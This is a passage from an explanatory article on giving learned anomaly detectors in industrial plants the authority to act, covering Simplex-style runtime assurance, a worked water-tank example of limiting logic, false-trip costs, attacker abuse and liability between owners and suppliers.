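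Operators may not be nearly this good. IIoT World, reporting on talks at an industrial security conference, describes two opposite biases. Some people accept the software's output without checking it, so their approval only adds delay. Others stop trusting it after false alarms, even where it outperforms people. An operator who has just seen 332 false alarms could easily reject the real one.

The operator also needs information that the attacker does not control. Help Net Security describes intruders, probably linked to Iran, who manipulated the displays at US facilities so that operators "saw numbers the attacker chose". CISA and its partners advise training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. But a gauge at the far end of the site is of little use to an operator who has 30 seconds to respond.

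Engineers must also decide what happens when the operator doesn't respond. In the tank example, suppose detection takes five seconds and the valve needs another five to close. That leaves the operator at most 40 seconds. If the valve closes only with approval, the tank overflows when the operator is distracted. If it closes unless the operator objects, a distracted operator won't stop a false alarm from closing it needlessly. The second design gives the detector authority to act unless a person quickly vetoes it. This makes sense for a short valve closure, but much less for tripping a reactor.

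### What counts as a fair comparison

Supporters of automatic action rightly point out that people and fixed thresholds make mistakes too. Conventional grid relays sometimes misoperate, and Spain's operators ran out of time before the 2025 blackout. CSO Online cites Dragos figures showing that fewer than one in ten industrial networks has meaningful monitoring. But people are also useful detectors. According to the same figures, 30% of Dragos's investigations in the previous year began when someone at a plant noticed that something seemed wrong.

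The case for a learned detector can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose an attack comes once every ten years and would cause $10 million of harm, each false trip costs $100,000, and a learned detector that acts alone prevents 95% of the harm. The table shows how many false trips a year would cancel the detector's benefit over each alternative, using invented success rates for the alternatives.

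| Alternative to the acting detector | Harm the alternative prevents | Extra harm the acting detector prevents a year | Break-even number of added false trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | $950,000 | 9.5 |
| Operators with fixed limits and ordinary alarms | 60% | $350,000 | 3.5 |
| The same operators and limits, plus the detector in alert mode | 85% | $100,000 | 1 |

The comparison in the last row is the fair test of authority, because the first two also include the benefit of better detection, which the owner could have had from an alarm. Few published experiments make the last comparison. For example, the learned relay in an earlier section was tested against a conventional relay with unsuitable settings, and Le and Stadler's agent was tested against other automatic strategies.

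### How verified logic can overrule a learned component

Sceptics doubt that anyone can verify a learned trip decision well enough, and published research supports them. Lamberts and colleagues found that papers on industrial detectors used an average of only 1.3 datasets each, so most results are weak evidence of how a detector would perform in another plant.

Supporters of the middle position reply that engineers can verify the limits instead. Their usual model is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers have since applied the idea, known more generally as run-time assurance, to aircraft and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

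- A high-performance controller, which may be learned and comes with no guarantee of safety.
- A simple safe controller, which can bring the system out of a dangerous situation.
- A monitor, which decides which of the two is in control.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a learned controller fills the 10,000-litre tank when electricity is cheap. The safe controller does nothing except close the inlet valve. The monitor checks the level once a second, and the valve takes five seconds to close. In the worst case, customers stop drawing water and the tank gains 30 litres a second, so up to

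30 × (1 + 5) = 180 litres

can enter after a check. The monitor must switch at 9,820 litres. If the level gauge can be wrong by 50 litres, it must switch at 9,770. The tank then cannot overflow, whatever the learned controller does, as long as the gauge, monitor and valve work.

With this design, engineers can retrain the learned part without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes this promise as a safety case that attaches "to the gate, not to the generator". However, the paper warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks the promise. If an attacker forges the gauge reading to show 8,000 litres when the tank holds 9,900, the monitor will not switch, so it needs a sensor that the attacker cannot reach.

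The safe controller should also work differently from the learned one, because copies can share design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out.

Simplex is less suited to a detector that can trip a plant. In the tank example, closing the valve is the safe fallback, and the monitor can always choose it. When a learned detector requests a trip, the trip is itself the fallback. Rejecting the request keeps the plant running, perhaps under an attacker's control, while granting it may stop the plant for no reason. A simple rule that cannot distinguish real alarms from false ones cannot make both choices safe.

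*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) accepts a similar limit for AI-proposed changes to cloud computing systems. Its gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change is right is still probabilistic.

Limiting the actions a detector can take reduces how much engineers must prove about false alarms, but not how much they must prove about missed attacks. If the plant depends on the detector to prevent an explosion, engineers must prove its ability to detect attacks to the same standard as any other safety function.

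### A worked example of limiting logic

Suppose the detector may close the tank's inlet valve. A small separate controller sits between the PLC and the valve and runs the limiting logic. The detector has a single wire to this controller, which can carry only "request" or "no request". The controller has its own level gauge and grants a request under five rules:

1. *Mode:* A key switch on site is set to normal supply. The logic refuses requests during start-up, cleaning and maintenance.
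2. *Device:* The request can only close the inlet valve.
3. *Level:* The tank holds more than 5,000 litres.
4. *Duration:* The valve returns to the PLC's control automatically after five minutes.
5. *Repeats:* The detector gets three closures in 24 hours. After that it can only raise alarms until an operator resets the count.

The time limit follows from the level rule. Customers draw 10 litres a second, so they use 3,000 litres during a five-minute closure, leaving at least 2,000 in the tank. A ten-minute closure could run the tank dry.

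With nine false alarms a day, the valve closes needlessly three times at most, for 15 minutes in total. The other alarms only notify the operator.

The rules still allow a useful response to a real attack. Suppose an attacker holds the valve open when the tank contains 9,000 litres. If the detector recognises the attack at once and keeps requesting closure, the following happens:

| Stage | Duration | Level at the end |
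|---|---|---|
| First closure | 300 seconds | 6,000 litres |
| Second closure | 300 seconds | 3,000 litres |
| The attacker refills the tank until the level rule permits another closure | 100 seconds | 5,000 litres |
| Third closure | 300 seconds | 2,000 litres |
| The attacker fills the tank | 400 seconds | 10,000 litres, and the tank overflows |

Because the detector has the authority to act, the operator in this example now has more than 23 minutes to decide instead of 50 seconds. This weakens the case for choosing between automatic action and human judgement.

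Several hazards remain:

| Hazard | Effect of the rules | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closure in an unfamiliar mode | Prevented | The logic also refuses a justified closure in that mode |
| Closure that lasts too long | Prevented | The valve may return to the attacker's control |
| Endless repeats | Prevented | An attacker can use up the three closures with false alarms and then strike |
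| Action on other equipment | Prevented | The detector cannot respond to an attack on that equipment |
| Wrong closure inside the limits | Limited to 15 minutes a day | If firefighters double the draw, a closure at 5,000 litres empties the tank in 250 seconds |
| Missed attack | None | The tank overflows after 50 seconds |

An early release at 2,000 litres would deal with the firefighters' case. A float switch that closes the valve at 9,500 litres would prevent the overflow in the missed attack, even if the plant had no learned detector. The detector is more useful against harm that no obvious fixed limit would prevent, such as an attacker wearing out the valve by cycling it at normal water levels.

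Limits of this kind work best for short, reversible actions, such as closing a valve for five minutes. A time limit cannot keep a trip short if the reactor needs 12 hours to restart, and a cap of one trip a month would still permit 12 false trips a year, or six days of lost production.

### A new way to stop the plant

Giving a detector this authority also lets an intruder stop the plant by forging a reading, as the STPA-Sec analysis found. Cary and Cebul warned in 2020 that false pressure readings could set off a pipeline's safety mechanism. They also described how attackers could trigger repeated false alarms until operators ignored a real one.

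One reply is that an intruder who already controls the equipment can stop the plant without fooling a detector. Help Net Security describes an attack on an Israeli food producer in which the intruder forced two valves open, flooding the refrigeration compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroying them.

But that attacker understood refrigeration, and many attackers don't know the process they target. ZionSiphon, malicious software aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a programming error, and its function for changing the process was unfinished. A detector with authority to trip a plant would let such attackers stop it without understanding it, because their clumsy behaviour would look abnormal and trigger the trip.

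Harmless background traffic could be enough to make a detector stop a plant. Over three months, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses, or about 16 per address. If the requests came at regular intervals and each one caused a trip, an exposed plant would stop about every six days.

Limiting logic also caps this harm. An intruder who fools the tank's detector can close the valve for at most 15 minutes a day. If the detector could act freely, the intruder could keep the valve closed until the tank ran dry.

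### Who answers for a false trip

When a conventional relay trips needlessly, investigators can usually find the setting that caused it and the engineer who chose it. With a learned detector, responsibility is shared by the company that trained it, the integrator that connected it, the owner who approved it and perhaps an operator who had 30 seconds to object. ISACA's *Scaling AI responsibly across industrial operations* warns that the distinction between "AI-assisted" and "AI-controlled" becomes less clear as systems begin to act.

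CISA and its partners want owners to agree on these roles with their suppliers in advance, partly to avoid disputes over liability after an incident. They also recommend recording the AI's decisions under its own identity, separate from that of any person or ordinary machine.

Limiting logic makes it easier to divide responsibility. An engineer can approve the five rules for the tank. A needless closure within those rules is a risk the owner accepted, while a six-minute closure breaks them and is a fault in the logic. If a detector acts without such limits and keeps adapting, the version that trips the plant may be one that nobody has approved.

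The contract also affects how the detector behaves. A supplier that pays for false trips has a reason to raise the alarm threshold, so that the detector misses more attacks, while a supplier liable only for missed attacks has a reason to lower it, so that the detector trips more often. Owners therefore need to agree targets for both kinds of error and keep control of the threshold.
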